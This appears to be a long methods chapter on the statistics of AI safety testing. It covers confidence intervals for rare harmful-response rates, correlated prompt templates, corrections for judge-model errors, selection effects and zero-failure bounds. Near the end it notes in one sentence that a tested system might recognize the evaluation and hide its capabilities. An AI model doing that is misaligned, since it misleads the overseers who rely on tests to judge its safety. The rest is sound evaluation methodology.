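With one response per prompt, the share of responses that are harmful equals the share of prompts that produced a harmful response. With several responses per prompt, the two can differ, and testers may report either the share of all responses that were harmful or the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful response in $k$ tries.

If each try has the same independent probability $p$ of failing, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ tries is

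$$1-(1-p)^k,$$

because $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that every try is safe. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that a 1 percent chance per try becomes about 60 percent over 90 tries, although no single try has become more likely to fail.

The formula applies to one prompt. Over a pool of $N$ prompts with different failure probabilities, the target is the average

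$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \left[1-(1-p(x))^k\right],$$

which is generally lower than the result of putting the average failure rate into the formula. The pools below all have a failure rate of 0.30 percent per response:

| Pool of prompts | 1 try (%) | 5 tries (%) | 10 tries (%) | 100 tries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.3% of the time | 0.30 | 1.49 | 2.96 | 26.0 |
| 1 in 10 fails 3% of the time, the rest never | 0.30 | 1.41 | 2.63 | 9.5 |
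| 1 in 100 fails 30% of the time, the rest never | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 1.0 |
| 3 in 1,000 always fail, the rest never | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Running each prompt more than once matters most when many prompts each have a small chance of failing. If a few prompts always fail and the rest never do, the first run already reveals every prompt that can fail.

Because the running test cannot distinguish between these pools, it shows only that the rate for 100 tries lies between the one-try rate and the figure from the simple formula. Applying these bounds to the two ends of the interval gives a range of 0.11 to about 48 percent, which is too wide to be much use. Ye reaches a similar conclusion for tests with several responses per prompt. When $k$ is much larger than the number of responses collected, the data give a useful lower bound on the rate but no useful upper bound, because a prompt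 that never failed in the test may still have a small chance of failing.

Mixing up the two kinds of rate can make a comparison meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues describe an older study of the model Llama 2 in which one attack method scored 89 percent with 392 responses per prompt and another scored 31 percent with one. A prompt with only a 1 percent chance of causing a failure per response would cause at least one failure in 392 independent responses about 98 percent of the time, so the gap does not show that the first method was better.

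The formula also doesn't apply when attempts depend on one another, such as when an attacker rewrites a request after each refusal. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run only one trial, which is the whole attack campaign. An independent repeat is a new campaign that uses a different operator or random seed and shares no information with the first.

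### The Claude 2 figures

The choice of unit can limit what readers learn from a disclosure. Kaur discusses an example from 2023, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported a test on 328 prompts that the company had kept out of training. In 4 cases, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the observed rate is 1.22 percent, with an exact 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent.

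However, the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640 responses. The 4 is a number of prompts, so dividing it by 1,640 would mix two units. If the testers flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful, there could have been from 4 to 20 harmful responses, an observed rate of 0.24 to 1.22 percent. According to the card, about half of the responses to one flagged prompt were harmful, which narrows the range only slightly.

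Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response is closer to what they would want to know, but the published figures do not support an interval for it. The card would have needed to report the total number of harmful responses and also how they were spread over the prompts, because five responses to one prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Under the same assumption about flagging, the interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent describes the chance of at least one harmful response in five tries at a prompt. A reader who read it as the chance that a single answer is harmful would probably overestimate that chance.

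### What counts as harmful

The rate an interval describes also depends on the judge's rule for what counts as harmful. Suppose the judge in the running example counted a response as harmful only if it gave usable help with something dangerous, and found 6 among the 2,000 responses. A second judge, scoring the same responses, also counts medical or legal advice given without a warning and finds 14 more. The observed rate rises from 0.30 to 1.0 percent, and the interval moves from 0.11–0.65 to about 0.61–1.54 percent. Both intervals can be correct, since they describe different rates for the same system.

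Nguyen and colleagues collected 100 responses from a small version of Llama 2 to each of 50 harmful requests, and counted a request as a failure if at least one response met their failure rule. The failure rate was 100 percent under a rule that counted any response without a listed refusal phrase. It was 50 percent under a rule that required another model to judge the response specific, convincing and not a refusal. Some of the responses counted under the first rule were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The first rule measures how often the model fails to refuse, which is a poor substitute for how often it gives harmful help.

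Differences can be subtler when the judge is a language model interpreting what "safe" means. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), several models scored the same responses. They mostly agreed about violence, but in another category the Haiku model marked most responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give advice in regulated fields. That standard is defensible, and it produces a much higher failure rate than one that allows careful advice.

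Even the wording of the judge model's instructions can affect its assessments. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares differently worded instructions with the same intended meaning, including some that call the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and others that call it a "seasoned content safety specialist". The same model's safety assessments differed meaningfully between wordings. A report that names only the judge model therefore leaves part of its scoring rule undefined.

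Chouldechova and colleagues separate the definition of harm from the judge that applies it. If the target is the rate of responses that truly meet a written definition, the judge's mistakes add error that the ordinary interval leaves out. The interval in the running example applies only to the judge's labels.

### Writing the target as one sentence

*Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations* (Binette and Reiter, 2024) brings these choices together in a framework adapted from international guidelines for clinical trials, where researchers have to decide in advance exactly which treatment effect they want to estimate. An evaluator specifies the population of interest, how to obtain and handle the data, what to measure on each item, and how to combine the measurements into one figure.

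In the running example, the measurement is the judge's label and the combined figure is a simple average, so the target can be written as follows:

*The target is the probability that the test's judge, applying its stated rule, labels as harmful one response from the tested version, at the test's settings, to one prompt drawn at random from the stated pool.*

The way a report handles unreadable judge outputs can greatly change its failure rate. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* reports that the researchers' software could not read 4.6 percent of the judge's outputs. At that rate, a test of 2,000 responses would have 92 unreadable outputs. If the judge labeled 6 of the other responses harmful, leaving out the unreadable outputs would give 6 failures in 1,908, or 0.31 percent, while counting them all as harmful would give 98 in 2,000, or 4.9 percent. Neither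 rate is likely to be exactly right, but readers can't tell what the rate means unless the report states which choice it made.

Binette and Reiter also show that a score from a random sample can measure the wrong quantity. They compared two programs for sorting 400 photographs of 40 people by identity, scoring each on how well it matched pairs of photographs. The first program scored 0.87 on the full set and the second 0.73. When they scored the programs on 10 people chosen at random, the second program scored higher about 66 percent of the time. A smaller group contains a larger share of matching pairs, so the score on 10 people measured a different quantity from the score on all 40.

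A reader can write a similar sentence for the rate their own decision depends on and compare the two. A hospital might want the probability that a patient's conversation with the system it plans to install contains at least one answer its doctors would consider dangerous. That rate differs from the one in the running example in its population, unit and definition of harm. Testing 20,000 prompts from the original pool would narrow the interval but would not remove any of these differences.

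## Checking whether the interval is wide enough

Once readers know which failure rate an interval estimates, they can check whether it is wide enough. The exact interval in the running example, 0.11 to 0.65 percent, accounts for chance in which prompts the testers drew and how the system responded. It does not account for prompts that resemble one another, mistakes by the judge, or the possibility that someone picked this result from several because it looked good. Many published intervals are also too narrow because their formula works badly when failures are rare.

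### Three formulas for the same 6 failures

Write $x$ for the number of failures, $n$ for the number of trials and $\hat p=x/n$ for the observed rate. Let $z=1.96$, since 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The most common formula is the normal approximation, which Miller recommends for tests with many questions:

$$\hat p\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}.$$

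For 6 failures in 2,000, the bell-curve formula gives an interval of 0.06 to 0.54 percent, with an upper limit well below the exact method's 0.65 percent. The formula assumes a symmetrical distribution, but counts of rare events are skewed. It also calculates the curve's width from the observed rate, so testers who happen to see too few failures get an interval that is too low and too narrow.

Edwin Wilson's method, from 1927, keeps the bell curve but takes its width from each candidate rate in turn. The interval contains every rate $p$ for which $|\hat p-p|\le z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Solving for $p$ gives

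$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

or 0.14 to 0.65 percent in the example.

Clopper and Pearson's exact method, from 1934, does without the bell curve. Its lower limit $L$ is the rate at which 6 or more failures would turn up only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit $U$ is the rate at which 6 or fewer would:

$$P(X\ge 6\mid L)=0.025,\qquad P(X\le 6\mid U)=0.025.$$

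The methods differ more in how often they are right than these intervals suggest. The last two columns below give the coverage of each method in tests of 2,000 prompts, for two possible true rates:

| Method | Interval for 6 in 2,000 (%) | Coverage if the true rate is 0.3% | Coverage if the true rate is 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.06 to 0.54 | 93% | 63% |
| Wilson | 0.14 to 0.65 | 94% | 92% |
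| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 0.11 to 0.65 | 96% | 98% |

The normal approximation does so badly at a true rate of 0.05 percent because about 37 percent of tests would find no failures, and the formula then gives an interval of zero width. When the interval misses the true rate, it also tends to be too low, which makes the system look more reliable than it is. At a true rate of 0.3 percent, about 6 percent of tests produce a normal interval entirely below the true rate, and less than half a percent produce one entirely above it.

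Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contain the true success rate on small tests. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100 percent, and simulated 200 tests at each rate for each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the intervals contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller tests.

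Most of the simulated rates were far from zero, where the formula works better. With 100 prompts and a true failure rate of 3 percent, its coverage is only about 80 percent. The title's warning about "fewer than a few hundred datapoints" can therefore mislead a reader of safety tests, because how well the bell curve fits depends largely on the number of failures. The running example has 2,000 datapoints but only 6 failures.

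Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, and consider exact intervals wider than necessary. The choice among these hardly matters for the running example, since the Bayesian interval is also 0.14 to 0.65 percent. The exact method is reasonable for a safety test because its coverage never falls below 95 percent. Bowyer and colleagues advise against the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results and also had poor coverage in their simulations. It would give about 0.10 to 0.55 percent here.

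A reader who knows the number of failures and the number of trials can recompute the interval in a few seconds. If the published limits are equally far above and below a small observed rate, the interval almost certainly comes from the normal approximation.

### Prompts that share a template

All of these formulas assume independent trials. In the running example, the testers drew each prompt separately from the pool, so the assumption holds even if some prompts resemble others. It would not hold if they had chosen 200 templates at random and written ten variants of each. A system that fails on one variant is more likely to fail on the other nine, so these 2,000 prompts would provide less information about the wider population of templates than 2,000 unrelated prompts.

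Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. Let $y_{c,i}$ equal 1 if the system failed on prompt $i$ of template $c$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2=\text{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\sum_i\sum_{j\ne i}(y_{c,i}-\hat p)(y_{c,j}-\hat p),$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error, the square root in the normal approximation. The added term compares every pair of prompts from the same template, and it is large when failures occur together.

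The standard error would stay at about 0.12 percentage points if the 6 failures came from six different templates, but would rise to 0.30 points if all 6 came from one, because they would then be closer to one independent failure than to six. When Miller ran reading and mathematics tests on Anthropic's models in 2024, clustered standard errors were 1.1 to 3 times the ordinary ones.

Testers can also estimate the loss before they run the test. If each template has $m$ variants and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two variants, the variance of the observed rate grows by the design effect,

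$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the effective sample size is 2,000/1.9, or about 1,050 independent prompts. Dividing the failure count by 1.9 as well and applying the exact method gives an interval of about 0.07 to 0.85 percent.

Real correlations can be much higher. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a test that generates many versions of school mathematics problems by changing the details in templates. Qiu tested a small mathematics model from 2024 on sets of 100 problems, drawn from either 100 templates or 10. Ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the model's score on the full set 99 percent of the time with 100 templates, but only 51 percent of the time with 10. With 10 templates, the results were more than three times as variable, but the intervals were about the same width.

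The correlation between variants was about 0.74. Qiu estimated it from one group of questions, then multiplied the width of intervals on other questions by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to 93 to 98 percent. In the running example, the same correlation would cut the effective sample size to about 260 and raise the upper limit to about 2 percent. Results may be less correlated across variants of a harmful request than across variants of an arithmetic problem, since a small change in wording can turn a refusal into an answer, so testers need to measure the correlation on their own prompts.

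Even a weak correlation matters when the groups are large. Qiu also examined SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the correlation between tasks from the same project was typically about 0.03. Even so, a score from 40 tasks drawn from only two projects was about as precise as a score from 26 tasks drawn at random.

Clustered standard errors become unreliable when a test has few clusters, because the testers have little evidence of how much templates differ. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on these errors had too little coverage on small tests. Qiu used a related method, resampling whole templates or projects, and found coverage of 85 percent with 10 templates and zero when all the tasks came from one project. When there are too few clusters, evidence of how much they differ has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier tests with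 more templates. A reader therefore needs to know the number of templates as well as the number of prompts.

### Randomness in the responses

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model switches between refusing and complying when it gets the same request again. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the model's random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

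Between 18 and 28 percent of requests received more than one label across the 20 responses, depending on the model. Some of that variation came from changing the temperature. With the temperature fixed at 1.0 and only the seed changing, the figure was 12.6 percent for Gemma 3 12B and 18.4 percent for Qwen3 8B. At a temperature of zero, where a model should always pick its most likely token, the figures were still 4.9 and 12.0 percent. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic and to inconsistency in the judge. Counting partial help as a refusal reduced the average across the four models from 24.9 to 11.4 percent. Much larger models may behave differently.

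Larsen concludes that one response per prompt is not enough for a reliable safety evaluation. This is right if the goal is to identify which prompts are dangerous. For Llama 3.1 8B, an older model in the study, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 responses to the same prompt only 92.5 percent of the time.

The exact formula already accounts for chance in both the prompts and the responses, so the interval in the running example isn't necessarily too narrow. Majority labels, which Larsen suggests for important decisions, would make the estimate worse. If 1 prompt in 100 fails 30 percent of the time and the rest never fail, the failure rate is 0.30 percent, but a majority vote over many responses would label nearly every prompt safe.

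Intervals are too narrow when testers rerun the same prompts with several seeds and report only the spread of the results. That spread reflects the randomness in the responses, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls "prediction noise", but leaves out the randomness in which prompts were sampled.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results, unless the lower temperature is the one testers want to study, because doing so can change the average as well as the noise. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 30 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.0 might never get one at zero, where the model always gives the likelier safe answer.

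The wording of the instructions is another source of variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats wording and the choice of test items as separate parts of the variance. If testers run all 2,000 prompts under one set of instructions, the interval applies only to that wording. They would need to try several equally reasonable wordings to learn how much the rate changes between them.

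### Mistakes by the judge

The interval also does not account for errors in the judge's labels. Readers usually care about the share of responses that careful human reviewers would label harmful. To estimate that share from the share the judge flags, they need the judge's sensitivity, $Se$, the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its specificity, $Sp$, the share of safe responses that it passes.

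If $p$ is the true failure rate, the judge correctly flags a share $Se\,p$ of all responses and wrongly flags a share $(1-Sp)(1-p)$. The rate at which it flags responses is therefore

$$q=Se\,p+(1-Sp)(1-p),$$

and solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

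Suppose the judge in the running example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.998. The corrected rate is then 0.001/0.898, or about 0.11 percent, just over a third of the observed 0.30 percent. On average, 2,000 responses would include about 2.2 harmful ones, of which the judge would flag 2. It would also flag about 4 of the roughly 1,998 safe ones. Two-thirds of the flagged responses would therefore be false alarms, because safe responses far outnumber harmful ones.

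Applying the correction to both ends of the exact interval gives a range of 0 to 0.50 percent. This assumes that the judge's error rates are known exactly, which they never are, and a small error in the specificity can change the result a lot. The corrected rate would be 0.22 percent with a specificity of 0.999 and zero with a specificity of 0.997.

The judge's error rates need their own intervals. Suppose people had reviewed 1,000 safe responses and found that the judge wrongly flagged 2 of them. The exact 95 percent interval for its false-alarm rate would be about 0.02 to 0.72 percent. Across that range, the corrected failure rate falls from about 0.31 percent to zero, before allowing for chance variation in the main test.

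Lee and colleagues combine the uncertainties in one formula. If people have labeled $m_0$ safe and $m_1$ harmful responses to measure the judge, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+(1-p)^2\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}+p^2\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right].$$

With 1,000 safe and 100 harmful responses, the term for specificity is about a third larger than the term for the main test, and the term for sensitivity is negligible. The standard error is 0.21 percentage points, nearly twice the corrected rate. Running more prompts past the same judge would shrink only the main test's term. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest a small pilot to decide how to divide the labeling between harmful and safe responses. At failure rates like this one, nearly all of it should go to safe responses.

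This extra uncertainty can change a decision. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a required limit, which for the hospital is 0.5 percent. With this judge, a system failing at exactly that rate would have about 0.65 percent of its responses flagged. If the judge's error rates were known exactly, the test would approve a system with less than about 0.35 percent of responses flagged, so the observed 0.30 percent would pass. When the error rates are estimated from the 1,100 labeled responses, the cutoff falls to about 0.27 percent and the same system fails. These cutoffs are approximate because the formula relies on the bell curve and, as Feng and colleagues warn, may be less accurate for rare failures.

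Other methods use the human labels more efficiently. Prediction-powered inference starts from the rate at which the judge flags responses and subtracts its average overcount on a sample that people have also labeled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples this has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction. A tuned version, PPI++, also adjusts how much weight the judge's labels get. Applying their formulas to the running example, with people labeling a further 1,000 randomly drawn responses, gives these standard errors:

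| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.21 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.19 |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 0.11 |
| PPI++ | 0.09 |

On average, people would find only about one harmful response in the 1,000, so these figures are rough. But they suggest that a judge with 99.8 percent specificity adds very little to the human labels when failures are this rare, and that the simpler corrections can give worse estimates than the human labels alone. For cases where human labels are scarce, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while restricting the error rates to ranges that the labeled data make plausible. This makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias.

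All of these methods need error rates that apply to the responses in the test, and published audits show how much those rates can vary. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human reviewer found that the judge had flagged 35 of 772 safe responses (4.5 percent) and missed 4 of 83 unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), reviewers found that the judge had flagged 43 of 314 safe responses (13.7 percent) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. Even at the lower false-alarm rate, a judge would flag at least 90 of the running example's 2,000 responses on average, so neither rate could apply there. Safe responses are presumably easier to recognize when the questions are ordinary than when they are hostile.

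Reusing a judge's error rates from a test on another model is risky for the same reason. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's responses became less accurate on those of other models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When the Gemma 4 31B model judged answers to biology questions, it scored 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. In one comparison between models, using the same error rates for each produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends reporting this measure, but when failures are rare, a high value doesn't guarantee that most flags are correct. The judge in the running example scores 0.898, and two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

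The simplest fix is for people to read all 6 flagged responses, which takes a few minutes and removes the false alarms. Missed failures are harder to rule out. Even if people also checked 500 of the 1,994 unflagged responses and found nothing harmful, the missed-failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 0.6 percent.

### Many categories and the best of several results

Safety reports often list separate failure rates for categories such as violence, self-harm and fraud. If a report gives 95 percent intervals for 20 independent categories, the chance that all 20 intervals contain the true rates is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent. On average, one of the 20 will exclude the true rate.

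A reader who needs all 20 intervals to be right at once can ask for 99.75 percent intervals, which divide the 5 percent chance of error equally among the categories. If one category had 6 failures in 2,000 prompts, its interval would widen to about 0.06 to 0.88 percent.

A milder correction is available for categories that a report singles out because of their results, such as the three with the lowest failure rates. If the report highlights 3 categories out of 20, each of their intervals has a confidence level of $1-3\times0.05/20$, or 99.25 percent. When the results are independent, this keeps the expected share of highlighted intervals that miss the true rate to at most 5 percent.

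Developers who choose between checkpoints, the versions of a model saved at different points in training, face the same problem as the buyer who picked the best of 200 systems. If ten checkpoints all have a true failure rate of 0.3 percent and their results on 2,000 prompts are independent, the one with the fewest failures will have about 2.6 on average, or 0.13 percent. Each checkpoint's observed rate is an unbiased estimate, but the lowest of the ten is on average less than half the true rate.

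Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied the same effect in public model rankings, where it inflates the winner's score. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks from each benchmark, ranked the models again, and measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on all the tasks. After rescaling for the smaller samples, they estimated that leading scores on 14 benchmarks were too high by 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. They also chose winners on half the tasks and scored them on the other half. The winners' scores were off by an average of 2.38 points before correcting for this inflation and 0.73 points after.

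This correction may not help much with rare failures. A checkpoint with no failures in the full test will have none in any resample either, so resampling can't show whether it was just lucky.

Outsiders often can't tell how many versions a developer tried. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, report that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public ranking platform before releasing the best. An ordinary confidence interval is too narrow for a result chosen this way, but how much too narrow depends on how similar the variants are. Variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so luck adds less to the best one's score. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones.

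The developer can avoid guessing by choosing a checkpoint on one set of 2,000 prompts and then reporting its failure rate on 2,000 fresh ones. The ordinary exact interval is valid for the second set because it played no part in the choice. Fresh prompts matter even more if the developer reads the failures and adjusts the next checkpoint to fix them. Yang and Chen's method doesn't cover that case, because each new version then depends on the results of the previous ones.

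## Reading a test that found few failures or none

Reports on dangerous kinds of request sometimes state that "no harmful outputs were observed". Suppose the test in the running example had found 0 failures in 2,000 prompts instead of 6. The observed failure rate would be zero, but a system that fails rarely can easily answer 2,000 prompts without failing. The result therefore supports an upper bound, which is the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the data, at a stated confidence level.

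### The rule of three

If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance that all $n$ responses are safe is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 2,000 prompts the bound is 0.15 percent. At any higher rate, fewer than 5 percent of tests this size would find nothing.

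The bound is easy to estimate in one's head. Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so the bound is about $3/n$. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand presented this "rule of three" to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged their fellow surgeons to remember the rule whenever a published complication rate is zero, and suggested using it for more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done an operation 100 times without a death can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only death rates above about 3 percent.

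If the deployed system gives a million responses a day like those in the test, a bound of 0.15 percent corresponds to 1,500 failures a day, though the test is also compatible with none. The two-sided 95 percent interval, the kind used in earlier examples, is 0 to 0.18 percent. Its upper limit is higher because that method allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error on each side.

The bound rises quickly with the first few failures:

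| Failures in 2,000 | 95% upper bound (%) | Failures per million responses at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 2,400 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 3,100 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 5,900 |

One borderline response can therefore matter a lot. If the judge calls it harmful instead of safe, the test goes from no failures to one, and the bound rises by more than half.

Priors also matter more here than they did with 6 failures. After a clean test, the uniform prior gives an upper bound of 0.15 percent, the same as the formula gives. Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common choice for someone with no information, gives about 0.10 percent. With 6 failures, the same two priors give 0.59 and 0.56 percent. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out this kind of conflict between supposedly neutral priors and recommends using real information about the event instead. The analyst who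 started from the favorable record of earlier releases, Beta(1, 2000), would now have a bound of about 0.07 percent.

The paper also warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when people use it in further calculations. An operator who hires enough staff to handle 1,500 failures a day has planned for the worst plausible rate, but the expected number under the uniform prior is about 500 a day.

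### How often a risky system would pass

The same formula can answer a question that testers should ask before they begin: if the system really does fail at some unacceptable rate, how likely is the test to miss it? Kaur calls this the false-certification probability. To keep it below 5 percent, testers need at least $\ln 0.05/\ln(1-p)$ independent prompts. The table compares the running example with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests:

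| True failure rate (%) | Chance that 520 prompts find nothing (%) | Chance that 2,000 prompts find nothing (%) | Prompts needed to keep the chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 299 |
| 0.1 | 59.4 | 13.5 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 29,956 |
| 0.001 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 299,572 |

Each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires about ten times as many prompts. Kaur compared the sizes of eight widely used test sets with these requirements. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed at a rate of 1 percent, but none has enough at 0.1 percent, as the largest has only 2,100.

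These percentages describe how often a system with a given failure rate would pass. As with the flu test, the share of clean results that are misleading also depends on how common risky systems are. Suppose developers test 100 systems on 2,000 prompts each, and half the systems have a true failure rate of 0.1 percent while the other half have a rate of 0.01 percent. About 7 of the worse systems and 41 of the better ones would pass with no failures, so about 14 percent of the clean results would come from worse systems. If 90 of the 100 were worse systems, that share would be about 60 percent.

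### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company, uses this kind of comparison to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. The argument compares two possible failure rates, an elevated rate $p_u$ and an acceptable rate $p_s$. A clean result multiplies the odds in favor of the elevated rate by the likelihood ratio

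$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

The further this is below 1, the more the clean result should reassure the reader. Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one. For the running example's 2,000 prompts, that gives the following results for someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely:

| Elevated and acceptable rates (%) | Factor by which a clean result favors the acceptable rate | Probability of the acceptable rate afterwards |
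|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | about 24,000 | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 and 0.05 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 0.01 and 0.005 | 1.1 | 52% |

A clean test of this size is nearly conclusive in the first case and nearly useless in the last. Kaur calculates that if testers can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result will at least double the odds in favor of the acceptable rate only when the elevated rate is above about 0.0014 percent. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

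The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator might think that releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. If the regulator starts from even odds that the system is safe, a test with no failures must shift those odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes 915 prompts if the elevated rate is 1 percent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 percent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 percent.

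Kaur also compares a clean result with a test that finds exactly one failure, and concludes that the clean result is the stronger evidence above a certain rate, which is about 0.035 percent for 2,000 prompts. This is correct, but above about 0.07 percent a single failure also favors the acceptable rate. At 0.1 percent the testers would expect 2 failures, and at an acceptable rate of 0.05 percent they would expect 1, so finding 1 is mildly reassuring. A single confirmed failure still shows that the system can produce that output, and no clean test can settle whether it can.

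The calculation requires independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. If the 2,000 prompts came from 200 templates, the evidence would be weaker than the table suggests. The answer also depends heavily on the two rates being compared. With an elevated rate of 0.1 percent, a clean result would shift the odds by a factor of 6 instead of 2.7 if the acceptable rate were a tenth of the elevated rate instead of half. Anyone who cites such a factor has to state both rates.

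Attack campaigns can provide stronger evidence per trial than ordinary prompts. Suppose a team of skilled attackers would succeed against 90 percent of unsafe systems but only 10 percent of acceptable ones. If one campaign fails, the odds shift by a factor of 9 toward the system being acceptable. With an elevated rate of 0.1 percent, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a failure to shift the odds as much. If the attackers would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable systems, one failed campaign would shift the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

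Kaur made up these success rates for illustration. To measure the first, testers have to run the attack on a model they know is unsafe, and the second is harder to establish. The estimate will also be too optimistic if the evaluated system recognizes the test and hides what it can do. The conclusion may suit companies that offer skilled attackers, but readers can easily check the arithmetic.

### Why testing cannot show extremely low failure rates

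Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Aviation rules required civil aircraft to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Such a strict limit makes sense, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that a complex program meets such a requirement before it enters service.

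They considered the best result a test can give, which is a period $t_0$ without any failure. Let $\lambda$ be the program's constant but unknown failure rate per hour. If the observer starts with no preference among values of $\lambda$, the updated distribution is $t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}$, and the chance of surviving a further time $t$ is

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\,t_0e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

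When $t=t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Testers would have to run a program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure to get an even chance of another billion.

The same reasoning applies to counts of prompts. Under a uniform prior, a system with no failures in 2,000 prompts has a 50 percent chance of having none in the next 2,000 and about a 0.2 percent chance of having none in the next million.

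Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting assumption is unrealistic, because engineers usually know something about a program. They also calculate how much prior confidence is needed to make up for a short test. In one example, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours, but testers can run it for only 1,000. The observer would need to give it a 46 percent chance of lasting a million hours before the test. The test raises this to 50 percent, so nearly all of the confidence comes from the observer's prior belief.

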